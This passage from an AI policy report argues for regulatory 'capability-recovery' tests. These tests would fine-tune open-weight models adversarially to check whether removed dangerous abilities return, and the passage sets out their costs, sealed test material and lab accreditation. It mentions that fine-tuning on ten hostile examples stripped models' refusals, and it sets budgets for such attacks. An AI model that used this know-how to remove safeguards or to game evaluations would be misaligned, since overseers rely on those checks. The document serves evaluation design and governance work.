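California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and incorporate national and international standards. The law does not prescribe any particular test.

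Large developers' duty to explain how they use standards could still support a capability-recovery test. If the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a protocol, these developers would have to address it in their frameworks. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a developer could use something else, but it would have to explain why publicly.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that it has removed dangerous biology knowledge from a model, and a researcher restores it in an afternoon. If no accepted test existed, the developer could argue that it relied on the usual benchmark. That defence would be much weaker if a published protocol would have exposed the problem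 for a few thousand dollars.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, now largely follows the Californian law, so it probably offers the same opportunities. In the EU, the Commission can similarly fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. In all three places, it may be easier to penalise a provider for falsely claiming to have removed a capability than for failing to run the test.

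### What developers have published

Casper and colleagues described gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with published hostile fine-tuning tests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports a similar study of the company's open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The description may still be literally true, because the company does not place either model at the frontier.

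OpenAI also had an outside group, METR, review how it tested whether hostile fine-tuning could push the larger gpt-oss model past OpenAI's "High" risk thresholds in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity (METR, 2025). OpenAI gave METR an early draft of its paper. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The study of Inkling was narrower. Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its own tests for dangerous abilities. The fine-tuned versions offered no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks, and remained comparable to other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The announcement gives no scores, token counts or training settings for the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning aimed to remove refusals, but a capability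 suppressed in some other way might need training on the subject itself to return.

Neither developer used a reference model to check a claim that a capability was absent. Thinking Machines does appear to see the need for such evidence. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes fine-tuning as the strongest test of whether data filtering reduces hazardous abilities. Such tests matter because filtering can fail. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.

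### Dividing the rules between three documents

The test's rules fit better in three documents than in a single legal text. Learning rates and attack methods change within months, while amending a law takes years, and developers must not see some of the test material.

| Part of the test | Law | Technical standard | Sealed annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Which hazards and which models | Which proxy benchmark stands for each hazard | None |
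| Attack | The attacker tier | Token budget, search space, number of trials and seeds | The random number that selects the settings |
| Comparison | Who must supply the reference model | What counts as a reference model, and which substitutes are acceptable | None |
| Data and questions | Who may hold hazardous material | Formats, file hashes and retirement dates | Held-out facts and unpublished questions |
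| Controls | A duty to use them | Types of control and how often a laboratory must pass | Which coded model is the control |
| Verdict | The consequence of failing, the burden of proof and the tolerated rate of false passes | Scoring, margin formula and error calculation | Exact scores, until the questions retire |
| Revision | Every few years | About once a year | New settings for every test |

Choices that depend on values belong in law. These include whether a rule for open weights should withstand a small skilled team or a well-resourced organisation, and what rate of false passes to tolerate, since both depend on how much risk the public accepts. Standards committees usually include people from the industry they write for, who would have an interest in lenient answers. The committees are better placed to work out what a small skilled team can afford this year and convert that budget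 into tokens.

The pass ceiling is harder to assign to either the law or the standard. It needs regular revision, which suggests the standard, but it also determines which models people may publish, which is a reason to set it in law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that it can adopt without reopening the main law. As a compromise, lawmakers could give it the same power over the ceiling and require it to consult the standards body first.

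A standards committee could also weaken the test without changing the law, for instance by choosing a search space that misses the strongest attacks. The law could guard against this by requiring the official attack to succeed on every positive control, and by setting a deadline for revising the standard once a researcher publishes a stronger attack.

The sealed annex also has to survive a legal challenge. Under the July regulation, a provider facing a fine may ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission can limit access to the unredacted documents to lawyers and technical experts whom the provider names but does not employ. If one of these experts joins the provider within three years of the investigation, both must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document altogether. A few people could therefore inspect a sealed question set for faulty questions,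 but the staff who train the next model could not see it.

The Commission can begin before 2030. The AI Office could publish a draft protocol and state that it will treat tests that follow it as state-of-the-art elicitation under the Code. Providers would not get the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard, but they would know what the regulator expects. The results would also show which parts of the protocol work before a standards body finalises it.

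### Who runs, pays for and accredits the tests

The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to first run the attack with the official program and submit the recovery curves. An accredited laboratory would then attack the final weights with the secret settings, and a government institute would score any hazardous questions. Failures that the developer could have found itself would rarely reach the laboratory.

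In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the aim as scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from a provider's management, finances and operations. Because the Code excuses companies that cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator, many models could go without an outside test if few laboratories qualify under this system.

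A capability-recovery test allows a regulator to measure a laboratory's skill directly instead of inferring it from credentials. A laboratory could earn accreditation by finding the hidden capability in coded positive controls and agreeing with other laboratories in a comparison trial. The regulator would withdraw accreditation if the laboratory's results drifted. This would also help new laboratories, which might do badly on a score based on past work.

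Payment is the hardest part of keeping testers independent. In product security testing under the Common Criteria, the developer usually pays a licensed laboratory, and a national authority checks the report and issues the certificate. The laboratory has a reason to please the developer, because a developer that fails can use another laboratory next time. Under the July regulation, the Commission must consider any contracts that an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but a laboratory that earned most of its income from developers would be an awkward choice for an official investigation.

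It would be better if developers paid a fee to the regulator, which would assign the laboratory. The regulation already allows the Commission to keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without a further selection procedure. Assigning laboratories partly at random would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

The fee can be small because the attack costs little compared with training the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full search of 144 runs at 305 million tokens each would cost about $39,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. Staff time would add to that cost, and the public would pay for the questions.

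A reference model requires a second training run. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that run would take about 5 million chip-hours at the speed measured in *Deep Ignorance* and cost some $15 million, about as much as the €15 million fine. The standard will therefore have to accept substitutes, with wider error margins, in all but the most dangerous cases.

Evaluators who work temporarily inside a company could check what it trained the model on. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on such "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get access much like an employee's. The Commission asks whether embedded evaluators should see training data and receive notice of new training methods. In a capability-recovery test, the data would let them check whether the filter did what the developer claims, and the notice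 would alert them to any treatment that makes the model harder to train. The workshop will also consider who should grade these evaluators, what they may publish and when a company may delay or redact their findings.

### The dispute over open weights

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue for strict margins in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and others at Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own GLM models. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a private one, and that hostile fine-tuning tests are necessary before release. Their main reasons are that the developer loses control of the model after release and that a version without safeguards is easy to share.

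The proposal carries some weight because a company that publishes open models helped to write it, but it gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners, then through an interface, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. They do not say whether the evaluations included a fine-tuning attack.

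A capability-recovery test would slightly change the argument for setting a lower capability threshold for open-weight models. One reason for a lower threshold is that users can make an open model more capable than it was on release. If the tester measures the model after a fine-tuning attack, the score already includes that gain, and a lower threshold would count it twice. The developer's loss of control over released weights remains a good reason for strictness. A regulator could therefore apply the same threshold to open and closed models, but test open models with a stronger attacker and accept fewer false passes for them.

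Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights does not address the real risk. He expects people who cannot get a model legitimately to turn to informal channels and unsupervised suppliers, which would leave regulators knowing less than before. Poorer countries would lose most, because few of them have the computing power to train their own models. He also points out that safeguards can be removed from private models too. Researchers removed those of an open model and of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten hostile examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

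Gomes's evidence for displacement is indirect, and includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their employees used forbidden AI tools. Neither shows what happens when a regulator delays the release of one model. The ten-example attack removed only a model's willingness to refuse. His argument also concerns limits on access, which a test does not itself impose. A developer whose model fails could still offer it through a monitored interface, which is close to the governed access Gomes prefers.

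As Gomes argues, the test should cover private models whenever customers can fine-tune them, since the danger is similar. He also identifies a gap in European law. A person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computation used to train the original. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.055 per cent, about 600 times less than that threshold. Someone who restored a dangerous capability and published the result would probably have no duties as a provider. Gomes takes this as a reason to control computing hardware instead, but it is also a reason to test the original model before anyone can modify it.

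The dispute depends heavily on what people can already download. If a foreign model with the same abilities is freely available, blocking a domestic one does little good and deprives its users of something useful. Thinking Machines released Inkling on this reasoning, and a ceiling based on the attacked scores of available models would write the same reasoning into the rule. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If the rule allowed each model to score 3 points more than the best one available, five releases could raise the ceiling by 15 points without any single decision looking reckless. The regulator should therefore set the ceiling on fixed dates, not after each release.

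Small developers have a fair complaint about the cost, but most of that cost comes from the reference model, which they need only if they claim that a capability is absent. Otherwise, they could run the attack alone and show that the model's best score stays below the ceiling. For a model with 7 billion weights, even a search of 72 runs would cost less than $8,000.

Tse and colleagues would go further and ask only for a simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier. That is sensible for most models, but a rule based on size or general ability could miss a small model trained mainly on virology. Basing the exemption on a model's score after a short fine-tuning attack would catch it, and would cost a university or start-up very little.
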